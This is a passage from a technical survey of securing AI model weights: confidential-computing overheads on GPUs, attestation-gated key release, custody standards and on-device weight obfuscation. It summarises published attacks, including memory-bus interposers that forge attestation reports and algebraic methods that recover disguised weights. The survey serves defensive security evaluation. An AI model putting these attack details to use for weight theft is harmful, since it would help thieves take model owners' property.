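Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed check, although their employer benefits from a low overhead figure. They ran each test with and without protection on the same host, disks and GPUs. The large model in most of their multi-GPU tests was MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters. With tuned software, 32 concurrent requests and outputs of 2,048 tokens, protection reduced its throughput by about 3% on eight B200s. On four GPUs, the loss was only 1.5%, because fewer GPUs had to exchange encrypted data, and the model still produced 94% as many tokens as on eight.

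In a single series of runs, the loss fell as outputs got longer, from 14.4% for 256-token outputs to 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. The GPUs first process the whole prompt, exchanging a lot of data over NVLink. Generating each later token involves much less communication, so the initial exchange takes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. NVIDIA tested no output shorter than 1,024 tokens, so its tests leave out many ordinary uses, such as classifying a document or answering a brief question.

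Asad and Grunseid also ran NVIDIA's test model, Qwen3.5-397B, on eight B200s. It lost 8.3% with 32 concurrent requests, about 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens. NVIDIA reported a 1.0% loss with a similar input but 1,024 output tokens. The GPUs and some software settings also differed, so output length may not explain the whole gap.

Confidential mode reduced throughput much more when the inference software lacked the changes needed to support it. A smaller Qwen model on one B200 lost 34–39% of its throughput under the standard release of SGLang, a popular inference program. With a 39% loss, a service that needs 100 GPUs would need about 164. A different model on a patched version lost less than 1% with up to 32 concurrent requests. The version of the inference software may therefore matter more than the choice of GPU for a company about to buy hardware.

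In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested two models on Google Cloud using a single H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. At a fixed rate of requests, confidential computing reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They give these reductions as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed instead of the unprotected one.

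Their study does report time to first token, which rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU results, the increase ranges from 2–10% for a well-configured model to 58% for the unpatched one. Neither these studies nor NVIDIA's table reports this delay for large models spread across several GPUs, where encrypted NVLink would slow prompt processing.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with Qwen, the protected server's throughput stopped rising at 32 concurrent requests, while the unprotected server's rose until about 40. Because the protected server was saturated at 32 requests, its median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds, against 2.9 seconds without protection. The researchers advise companies with similar systems to start by reserving 15–25% extra capacity, then measure their own workload. They did not profile the system closely enough to show how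 much of the slowdown came from the H100 and how much from software.

Training runs more slowly when the weights are protected. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s, training steps took 11–13% longer at the recommended settings and 24% longer for one model in FP8. Confidential mode also blocks the usual direct path between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data moving between servers has to go through the CPU and the slow encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this, but it would affect the largest training runs and any model too big for one server.

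### Attacks on the memory bus

The CPU is the easier physical target because its memory is on removable modules. Since 2025, three published attacks have used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only against DDR4, an older type of memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

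These attacks exploit a compromise in how server CPUs encrypt memory. Intel's TDX uses a mode called AES-XTS. For a 16-byte block *P*, the encrypted block is

*C* = AES(*K*, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *K* is the key and *T* is a mask that depends on the memory address. Unlike AES-GCM, this has no number that changes with every write. The same value at the same address therefore always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who learns what certain values look like can recognise them later without breaking AES. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Server chips support up to 1 TB.

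For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer and recording equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating-system kernel. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but fifteen according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

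Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and extracted a key that Intel's attestation reports depend on. The key let them sign a report stating that any machine was genuine TDX hardware. They also recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. AMD had added a feature to those chips that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the platforms the DDR5 work concerns.

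Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU work without protection while still passing the checks. They did not read weights out of a GPU, but the attack is just as serious for a model owner. A thief who has the encrypted model file could use a forged report to request the data key, decrypt the weights on an ordinary machine and copy them.

### Who can accept the manufacturers' reply

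Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope, because they expect the data centre to keep strangers away from the hardware. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position. Intel also told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in current CPUs with an update.

NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, which they explain as ensuring that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe connection, but it depends on Intel or AMD to protect the DDR memory, and both companies exclude this kind of attack from what they protect against. Some sellers promise more. Red Hat writes that its system prevents even an administrator with physical access to the server from accessing a model. TEE.fail contradicts that claim for the Intel and AMD processors that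 Red Hat's system uses.

The reply is reasonable for a company that runs its model in a well-guarded data centre and mainly worries about remote hackers or other tenants. The forum post points out that a random attacker can't walk into one of Google's data centres and attach an interposer. It adds that the guards are then the only barrier, so a technician with brief access could carry out the attack.

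Guards at the company's own site do not help if its key service accepts any genuine Intel machine. A thief could buy a server, extract the server's key at home and use it to forge a report. So the model owner must also release keys only to particular machines or to machines in particular places. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved CPUs or proof that the machine is in a secure data centre, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to provide such proof.

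The reply is inadequate for a developer that installs its private model in a customer's data centre. If the customer is a bank that owns the server, the bank's staff can open the machine and control the host operating system. Confidential computing still stops them from simply copying the file, so theft takes more effort and is hard to pass off as an accident. But the developer also needs sealed hardware, inspections or an enforceable contract.

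Confidential computing is also inadequate on its own against the SL4 state attackers for whom RAND recommends it. These attackers can easily afford equipment that costs under $1,000, and they may be able to bribe a technician. Against them, confidential computing protects the weights only as well as the operator controls physical access to the servers.

### Side channels and software flaws

Some attacks on confidential machines use only software, so the manufacturers' reply about physical access does not apply to them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor. The attack first runs code on AMD's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware. It then exploits weak access controls to read a secret stored in the chip. AMD uses this secret to derive the key that signs attestation reports,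 so an attacker can, as with TEE.fail, produce convincing reports for a machine that isn't secure.

Other attacks use side channels, in which an observer learns a secret from timing, memory access patterns or other traces of a computation. TDXdown, for example, interrupts a TDX machine so often that the attacker can step through a program and count its instructions. Heckler sends false interrupts to change what a confidential virtual machine does. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, HyperTheft extracted model weights in 2024 by watching encrypted memory change. Security researchers keep finding such flaws, and manufacturers fix some through firmware updates, so a confidential machine needs regular patching like any other server.

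The weights of a large model on a GPU are hard to steal with these methods because they pass through the CPU only during loading, then stay in GPU memory, and the attacker would have to recover hundreds of gigabytes from faint traces. The data key is an easier target because it is only 32 bytes long and decrypts the whole file. A careful operator therefore erases the key, along with any copy of the weights in CPU memory, as soon as loading finishes.

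NVIDIA tries to limit side channels on the GPU by disabling its performance counters in confidential mode, but this also prevents engineers from using their normal tools to find out why a protected server is slow. A separate development mode turns the counters back on, but the GPU's report identifies that mode, and the standard check rejects it.

Isolation also doesn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the virtual machine. The inference server has to read the weights, so an attacker who takes control of it can read them too. A malicious request might exploit a bug in the server, or an engineer might load a pickle file with hidden code. The CPU and GPU would still encrypt data as it left each chip, but this wouldn't stop the attacker, because the hardware treats the compromised server as an authorised program. The attestation report would also remain valid, because it identifies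 the software loaded at startup but can't show whether that software has a bug.

The owner can reduce this risk by putting as little as possible inside the protected machine. An inference server needs no remote login, package installer or general web access. Removing them gives an intruder fewer ways in, makes it harder to send the weights out, and makes the contents easier to review before the owner approves them. Updates then take more work, because every software change alters the measurements that the key service must accept.

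## Releasing the decryption key only to a verified machine

Suppose a developer licenses a private model to a bank that insists on running it on its own servers. The bank wants its records to stay in its data centre, and the developer doesn't want the bank to copy the weights. An ordinary key management service can't prevent this copying, because it checks the identity of the program asking for the key, and the bank's administrators decide which program gets which identity. They could give the approved identity to a program that decrypts the weights and saves them to disk.

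The developer therefore has to check what the machine is running, and attestation provides the evidence. The hardware signs a report on itself and its software, and a key broker releases the data key only if the report meets the developer's conditions. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Asad and Grunseid's employer about its own product, uses much the same example. The customer can store the encrypted model, but a different program gets no key, and neither does the approved program if someone starts it with different settings.

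### The exchange step by step

The developer has to prepare before it ships anything. It builds and signs the software image that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and gives the broker a list of reference values, which are the measurements it will accept. A measurement is a hash of what the machine has loaded. Where software loads in stages, the machine updates the measurement at each stage:

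*M*ₙ = hash(*M*ₙ₋₁ ‖ hash(*S*ₙ)),

where *S*ₙ is the software loaded at stage *n* and ‖ joins two strings. Changing one stage changes every later value. Malicious software that loads late can't restore the expected measurement, because it can only add to it.

The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. Some details come from *Remote Attestation*, in which Cohere, a company that builds language models, explains how its customers can check its servers.

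1. The bank's server starts a confidential virtual machine from the developer's image, and the hardware measures the firmware, kernel and other software as they load.
2. The virtual machine generates a pair of transport keys. The private one never leaves its protected memory.
3. It contacts the broker, which sends back a challenge, a random number that is valid only once.
4. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. Both reports include the challenge, and the CPU's report also covers the public transport key.
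5. The broker checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to Intel or AMD and to NVIDIA. It checks that no certificate is on a revocation list and that the reports answer its own challenge.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values, and confirms that debugging is off and that the GPU is in confidential mode.
7. It encrypts the data key with the public transport key and sends it.
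8. The virtual machine recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The challenge stops the bank from recording an approved machine's report, changing the software and then sending the old report. The transport key prevents a relay, in which a rogue program passes the challenge to an approved machine and returns that machine's genuine report to get the data key. Because the report covers the approved machine's transport key, the rogue program would receive a data key that it can't decrypt.

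The broker needs reports from both processors because the weights pass through both. Intel explains that the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data the GPU receives. If the bank attached a genuine, correctly configured GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, the host could read the weights before they reached the GPU.

The developer can check the evidence itself or let someone else do it. Cohere uses both methods, though its purpose is to let customers check a server before they send it data. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side examines the CPU's report directly. On Intel machines, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token valid for only a few minutes. A developer that relies on such a service has less software to maintain, but a mistake by the service could release the key. The developer can hardly check the GPU's evidence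 entirely on its own. Even when Intel's service runs its GPU check locally, it gets the reference data from NVIDIA.

### NVIDIA's design for customers' clusters

Many companies run their AI software on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of servers and restarts those that fail. It runs containers in groups called pods, and administrators can normally open a command line inside any pod or read its memory from the host. *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, published by NVIDIA in 2026, is a reference architecture for running private models on such clusters. According to its *Introduction*, developers usually either sell access over the internet, which protects their weights, or give customers the weights, which protects the customers' data. Confidential computing is meant to protect both.

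The design uses confidential containers. An open-source program, Kata Containers, starts each pod inside its own small confidential virtual machine. Kubernetes can still schedule, monitor and restart the pod, but the bank's administrators can't look inside it.

Giving each pod its own virtual machine also makes the attestation more specific. Confidential AI's product puts a whole Kubernetes server inside one confidential virtual machine. Its launch measurements cover the server but not the containers that start later, so two pods running different programs would produce the same report. If the broker relied on those measurements alone, any pod on the server could request another pod's key, so the company had to add a separate proof of identity for each workload. NVIDIA's approach avoids this problem, but it doesn't support splitting one GPU among several virtual machines, so even a small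 model takes up a whole GPU.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties. In the example, the bank is both the data owner and the platform operator.

| Party | Controls | Should have no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving image, accepted measurements, conditions for releasing the key | The customer's data stores and platform logs |
| Data owner | Who may use the model, what data goes in, where answers go, what the logs keep | Readable weights and model keys |
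| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, cluster, network and storage | Readable weights, model keys and the memory of the running pod |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | The confidential runtime, its guest image and the attestation software | Readable weights and the customer's data |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verification rules and the key service | Administration of the cluster, by default |

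The developer can verify that the weights become readable only in the approved software on approved hardware. The bank can verify that the same software is handling its data, and it also controls the network. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows incoming requests only from an approved gateway, and outgoing connections only to the key service, the image registry and NVIDIA's source of reference data.

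These network limits protect the bank if the developer supplies a malicious image, which NVIDIA's design does not guard against. The bank could also ask to review the source code or have an outsider rebuild the image. Cohere publishes the code of its protected servers so that anyone can rebuild it and check that the result has the expected measurements. A developer could do the same with its serving software and still keep the weights secret.

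Attestation can't stop the bank from deleting the pod, blocking its network connection or refusing to run it. This doesn't threaten the weights, but a developer who charges by use depends on the bank to keep the service running.

The location of the key broker matters more. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* makes the model provider or its delegate responsible for the broker. In a related design that uses whole confidential virtual machines instead of containers, NVIDIA puts the keys and the release conditions in a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the bank's staff could edit the conditions, they could approve their own program, much as an intruder with a cloud administrator's account can edit a key's access policy. The developer should therefore run the broker somewhere the bank doesn't control, or inside its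 own confidential virtual machine, as Confidential AI does.

### Microsoft's guidance for edge systems

Some customers run models in factories, hospitals, shops or vehicles, close to where the data originates. For these edge systems, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) follows the same basic rule as NVIDIA, which is to release a key only after receiving evidence about the machine. NVIDIA specifies software versions, responsibilities and tests for a data centre, while Microsoft offers principles but no configuration that a customer could install. Microsoft does, however, address three problems that NVIDIA's design covers only briefly or omits.

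Attestation identifies the platform, but an approved platform can still load a model that an attacker has altered. Microsoft therefore also asks for provenance, which is evidence of where each file came from and how it was built. A signature alone may not be enough, because a compromised build machine can produce a correctly signed but harmful file. Microsoft treats the build machine as another system that has to prove its state, and continues the chain of evidence back to hardware that the verifier accepts.

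Microsoft treats the key's release as a lease, which expires unless the machine keeps producing fresh evidence that it is in an approved state. If the owner withdraws approval at a random moment during a lease of *L* hours, the machine keeps its access for *L*/2 hours on average and *L* hours at most. For a one-day lease, the average is 12 hours.

Short leases are a problem at sites without a reliable connection, which are Microsoft's remaining concern. A disconnected machine can't be notified that the owner has withdrawn approval, or renew its lease with a distant broker. A 30-day lease would keep a remote factory running through most network failures, but it could also let a compromised machine run for a month. Microsoft's answer is to check and enforce the rules locally, and to postpone risky operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. With local checking, as with NVIDIA's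 on-premises key service, the machine that guards the key is in the customer's building, which is a drawback for the model owner.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a proposed standard for these agreements, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, on the standard's purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

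A manifest, as Siddique describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, is a signed file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and the kinds of hardware evidence the broker requires. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The broker has to be told in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise the bank could write a lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and submit it with the request.

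The exchange is essentially the one described above, with a single-use challenge and a data key encrypted for one particular launch. WCM also requires the protected software to renew its authorisation on a schedule, and to stop answering requests and erase its key if it fails to renew in time.

WCM is an early version for developers, and outsiders can check only part of it. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also reported that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. Matching builds help outsiders confirm that nobody has tampered with the kit, but they don't test whether the exchange is secure.

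The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), covering the manifest's signatures, the release of the key, custody while the model is running, and models derived from the original. The tests use synthetic certificates in place of the manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Anyone can therefore confirm that the program makes the right decision when it receives a given report, but only OPAQUE's own statement supports the claim that it works with real chips. Siddique describes the test run as a self-test, not an independent certification. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the hardware it plans to use.

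### When an update changes a measurement

Siddique ran a small example from WCM's demonstration with version 0.28.2 of the kit. The first request contained the approved measurement, and the broker released the placeholder key. The second contained a different measurement, representing a modified server, and the broker withheld the key because that measurement was not on the manifest's list.

A legitimate update has the same effect. Suppose the developer fixes a security bug in the inference server that runs the bank's model. The corrected image has a new hash, so the broker would refuse it as readily as a malicious one. The update has to happen in this order:

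1. The developer builds the new image and records its measurement on a test machine.
2. It signs new release conditions that accept both the old and the new value.
3. The bank restarts its servers on the new image, a few at a time.
4. The developer removes the old value once every server has moved.

If the bank restarts its servers before the developer has approved the new value, the servers get no key and the service goes down. If the developer forgets to remove the old value, anyone who controls the cluster can start the old image, obtain the key and exploit the bug. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the old measurements in case the update has to be undone. The developer can do this safely by keeping them on file and accepting them again only if the new version fails.

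The bank's own maintenance can cause the same trouble. According to NVIDIA's table of changes, updates to firmware, the host's kernel or the GPU driver require new reference values, or at least a new check. The bank would normally install an urgent firmware fix the same night, but now it must first get approval from whoever runs the broker. A mistake may stay hidden for weeks, because a running server already has the weights in memory. If a power cut then made every server restart at once, the broker would refuse them all.

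The work grows with the number of customers. A developer with 20 customers, each making two such changes a month, would have to approve 40 changes a month and confirm each time that the new value belongs to a genuine update. An employee who approves the changes without checking them in effect switches off the protection.

Besides updates, NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists expired reference data, a GPU in the wrong mode and a broker that is out of service as reasons for a refusal. In all these cases the system is supposed to fail closed, meaning the machine gets no key. Anjuna, which sells software for confidential containers, documents that its key service also refuses AMD machines if its copy of AMD's revocation list is missing or out of date. The operator can restore service by allowing an older list, but the broker may then accept a chip that AMD has since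 revoked.

The bank's service therefore depends on the developer's key service whenever a server starts, or all the time if it uses leases. The first general release of NVIDIA's confidential containers does not cover running the broker on several machines to keep it available if one fails, so operators have to arrange that themselves.

NVIDIA recommends testing before production that the key is withheld when it should be, using a key and a model that contain nothing secret. An approved pod should receive the key. The key should be refused if the image has been altered, the GPU is outside confidential mode or the reference data has expired, and an administrator should be unable to open a command line in the pod. For a developer about to hand over a model, passing these tests on the bank's machines is much stronger evidence than passing WCM's 91 cases, because real hardware produces the reports.

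### Flaws, stolen keys and revocation

Attestation can't reveal flaws in approved software, so the developer has to look for them before approving the image. In Siddique's example, a server that has a function for exporting the weights still has it after attestation.

Most attestation also checks the machine only at startup. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) warns that a machine can pass the check and later load unauthorised code or begin sending data out. The draft, written at the American research organisation MITRE with two companies, proposes repeated checks of the platform, the software image and the running system. The program that evaluates the evidence would run inside the protected boundary, possibly at a higher privilege level than the operating system it examines. It would send out only a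 signed result, and the owner could cut off access to keys if the machine failed.

How much this helps depends on how often the checks run. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the 397 GB Qwen model in a little over five minutes, so an hourly check could easily come too late. The developer would still learn of a theft that might otherwise go unnoticed.

A stolen hardware key, like the one extracted in the TEE.fail attack, is harder to deal with. Pogorelec notes that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it from the hardware. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

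A list of approved chips blocks keys extracted from servers bought elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the bank from using keys extracted from its own servers, which have to be on the list.

In NVIDIA's design, a provider can disable a model's key to prevent the next start, but this doesn't stop a server that has already loaded the weights, because it no longer needs the key. A lease can end the service earlier if the protected software enforces it. The software then needs a clock that the bank can't slow down, and it has to erase the weights from GPU memory as well as the key. WCM's rule covers only the key, and Siddique concedes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory has been cleared.

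## Protecting models on devices whose accelerator is not trusted

Recent data-centre GPUs have their own trusted execution environments, but phones, cameras, laptops and many servers lack such accelerators. Their only trusted execution environment is a small area on the CPU, such as TrustZone on Arm chips or SGX on some Intel chips. The accelerator, a GPU or a neural processor, is outside that area, so whoever controls the device can read everything the accelerator processes.

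The trusted area could hide the weights, but it is too small and slow to run a large model. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a laptop with SGX. They reported that image models ran roughly 20 to 40 times slower inside the trusted area than on the unprotected GPU, and that the language models did not fit.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that lets a phone's trusted and ordinary sides take turns using the neural processor. Most other designs leave the accelerator exposed and either keep part of the model inside the trusted area or disguise the weights before the accelerator gets them.

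### Keeping part of the model inside

The simplest split is by layer. The DarkneTZ system puts a model's last layers in the trusted area, while Serdab puts the first layers there. In both cases, a thief can copy all the other layers directly.

NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of a model's weights, or about 2,200 in a model with 110 million, and keeps the true values in the trusted area. It chooses weights that the model fails without. However, the altered weights can stand out. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) explain in *MirageNet* that a trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted, while replaced values form visible clusters. A thief who finds the clusters has to retrain only those weights.

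### Masking the input and disguising the weights

The alternative is to let the accelerator compute on altered numbers and have the trusted area correct the result. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *X* = (2, 3) by a weight matrix *W* with columns (1, 2) and (4, 5). The correct answer is

*XW* = (2×1 + 3×2, 2×4 + 3×5) = (8, 23).

The trusted area picks a random mask *K* = (10, 7) and sends the accelerator *X* + *K* = (12, 10). The accelerator returns (32, 98). The trusted area subtracts *KW* = (24, 75) and gets (8, 23). In general,

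(*X* + *K*)*W* − *KW* = *XW*.

This hides the input *X*, but the accelerator still needs *W* itself. Hiding the weights requires a different transformation. Adding a random matrix *R* to the weights and subtracting *XR* afterwards would hide them, but it would save the trusted area no work. Computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, and the trusted area can't do it in advance because *XR* depends on the input.

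Designers therefore use disguises that take little computation to undo. For example, the trusted area could triple the first column of *W*, double the second and swap them, giving (8, 10) and (3, 6). The accelerator multiplies *X* by these columns and returns (46, 24). The trusted area swaps the results back and divides them by 3 and 2, which again gives (8, 23).

Another disguise that takes little computation is a low-rank mask, a matrix *AB*ᵀ built from two narrow matrices. For a layer 768 numbers wide, an ordinary multiplication takes about 590,000 steps per token, while correcting for a mask of rank 2 takes about 3,000.

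The trusted area can compute *KW* in advance for an input mask *K*, but each new mask needs its own *KW*. Some systems therefore store a few masks with their results and mix them to make new ones. With ten stored masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space, although the data may have thousands of dimensions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses this weakness to attack TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and relies on masks to keep the shuffle secret. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

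### What an attacker can recover

A study from September 2026 shows how little these cheap disguises hide. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes all use some combination of four operations. Two of them are shuffling and scaling columns. The others add a low-rank mask or a sparse mask, which changes only a few entries. Any combination can be written as

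(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *S* is the sparse mask, *L* the low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the shuffle.

The attacks covered five of the schemes and the full combination. The attacker controls the device, knows which public model the developer started from, and can query the protected model to label a set of examples, at most 1% of the original training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies over ten model-task pairs.

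| Scheme | Disguise | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffle | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and shuffle | 90.3% |
| All four operations combined | | 90.0% |
| *For comparison: no disguise* | | 91.1% |
| *For comparison: public model and examples only* | | 62.5% |

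The disguises lowered the stolen model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and all the tasks were classification, so the experiments don't show how well a stolen chatbot would write. But the weakness is in the algebra, which is the same for larger models.

The public base model helps the attacker because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. In the small example above, suppose the public model has columns (1, 1.9) and (4.1, 5). The disguised columns (3, 6) and (8, 10) point in almost the same directions as (1, 1.9) and (4.1, 5), respectively, so the attacker can undo the swap by matching directions, then estimate the scaling by comparing lengths. A sparse mask barely changes a column's direction, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of its many dimensions. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples corrects most of the remaining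 errors.

A developer that trains its model from scratch gets some protection, because the attacker has no public model to use as a guide. However, Saini and colleagues' attack on TransLinkGuard does not need one.

ArrowCloak shows how hard it is to patch this kind of scheme. Its designers had broken earlier disguises by matching directions, so they added a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). Because every column contains some of the same vector, standard matrix methods can estimate that vector and remove it. Without querying the protected models, the researchers made copies of three classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94–99.5% of inputs.

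ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had rewritten their own problem to look like Learning with Errors, but had not shown what the claim required, which was that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

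Using more secret vectors weakens the attack. With 64 of them, a stolen sentiment classifier still agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give. But the layer is only 768 numbers wide, so correcting for 512 vectors cancels much of the saving that justified using the accelerator.

### Why changing keys can help the attacker

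Changing keys often is normally good practice, but with these disguises it can help an attacker, because each new key produces another partly readable version of the same weights to compare. AES avoids this problem, since even a hundred copies of the same file encrypted under different keys give an attacker nothing useful to compare.

If the accelerator holds *W* + *L*₁ one day and *W* + *L*₂ the next, an attacker can subtract one from the other to cancel the weights and leave *L*₁ − *L*₂. Since each mask covers only a few dimensions, the difference reveals which ones, and the attacker can read the weights in all the others. A second pair of versions, with masks in different dimensions, reveals the remaining weights. Zhou and colleagues' attack needs four versions, which it first compares to undo the shuffling that changes between them. On BERT, a small language model, it matched every column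 correctly.

Keeping one key forever is not safe either, because Liu and colleagues' attack needs only the disguised weights and the public model. Zhou and colleagues propose mixing rows and columns together so that no original direction remains. Against this version, their attack did no better on average than an attacker who ignored the disguised weights. However, they tested it only with the existing attack, and ArrowCloak also looked safe until someone designed an attack for it.

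### Amulet and MirageNet

Most disguises also slow the model down, because the trusted area has to correct the result after every layer. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds. The GPU spent about 6 of those milliseconds computing, and the rest went to moving, disguising and correcting data.

Amulet, the system by Mao and colleagues, needs only two exchanges with the trusted area per inference, one to disguise the input and one to recover the output. It surrounds the weights with dense random matrices that cancel from layer to layer. In simplified form, the accelerator receives *PXQ*₀ and the disguised weights *Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁, and computes

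(*PXQ*₀)(*Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁) = *PXWQ*₁.

The result is still disguised, and the next layer's weights begin with *Q*₁⁻¹, so the accelerator can continue without help. Functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't work on numbers mixed in this way. Amulet therefore temporarily converts the mixture into a shuffle within a larger matrix, applies the function and converts the result back into a mixture.

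Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected GPU inference, and about 2.9 times as long for the GPT-2 family of language models, excluding preparation. Every inference needs fresh masks for the input and the steps between layers, and preparing them took 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. The device can prepare masks while idle, but a chatbot runs its model once for every token. If each run needs its own masks, a 100-token answer from that model would need more than a minute of preparation. Amulet also increases storage, roughly tripling it for the larger image models.

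Amulet's security claim is much stronger than those of the other disguises. Mao and colleagues give a proof that an attacker who sees everything outside the trusted area learns nothing about the weights, however much computing power the attacker has. The attacker can still query the model and train an imitation, which Amulet isn't designed to prevent. The owner of a local device can do this freely, and the developer may have no log of the requests.

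The claim appears too strong for the scheme as published. The proof assumes that the masks come uniformly from all invertible matrices, but no such uniform distribution exists over the real numbers. It also treats layers separately, although some of them share masks. In an attention block, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, the accelerator holds two of the weight matrices as *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*. Multiplying them gives

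*N*⁻¹(*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ)*N*,

which has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers that characterise a matrix) as *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ. The attacker therefore learns those eigenvalues exactly. They don't give away the weights, but they are more than zero information. Zhou and colleagues did not examine Amulet, so their attack is not evidence that it fails.

MirageNet protects only image models built from convolutions, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across a picture. It subtracts a random combination of shared kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The trusted area then reassembles the results. Zheng and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and about 71% of their baseline's throughput, compared with 56% for an earlier scheme. A thief's copy did worse than one trained from queries alone.

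However, MirageNet's algorithm subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting one disguised kernel from another cancels the mask and leaves the difference between the originals, apart from the shuffling. This resembles the shared structure that Liu and colleagues exploited in ArrowCloak, so MirageNet needs testing against a similar attack before anyone relies on it.

### Homomorphic encryption

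Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the accelerator, but although it is getting faster, it is still far too slow for large models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) reported that Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts, took 366 seconds on one H100 to read a 128-token prompt, before writing any of the answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight GPUs. Without encryption, an H100 needs a small fraction of a second.

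Both systems encrypt the user's input but leave the weights readable. Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation, because multiplication is especially demanding when both numbers are encrypted, as *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes. Encrypted weights also take up much more space. *DeRelayL* (2026), a design for shared training that encrypts weights this way, assumes that the extra computing, memory and storage are acceptable.

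## What intrusion detection watches in AI systems

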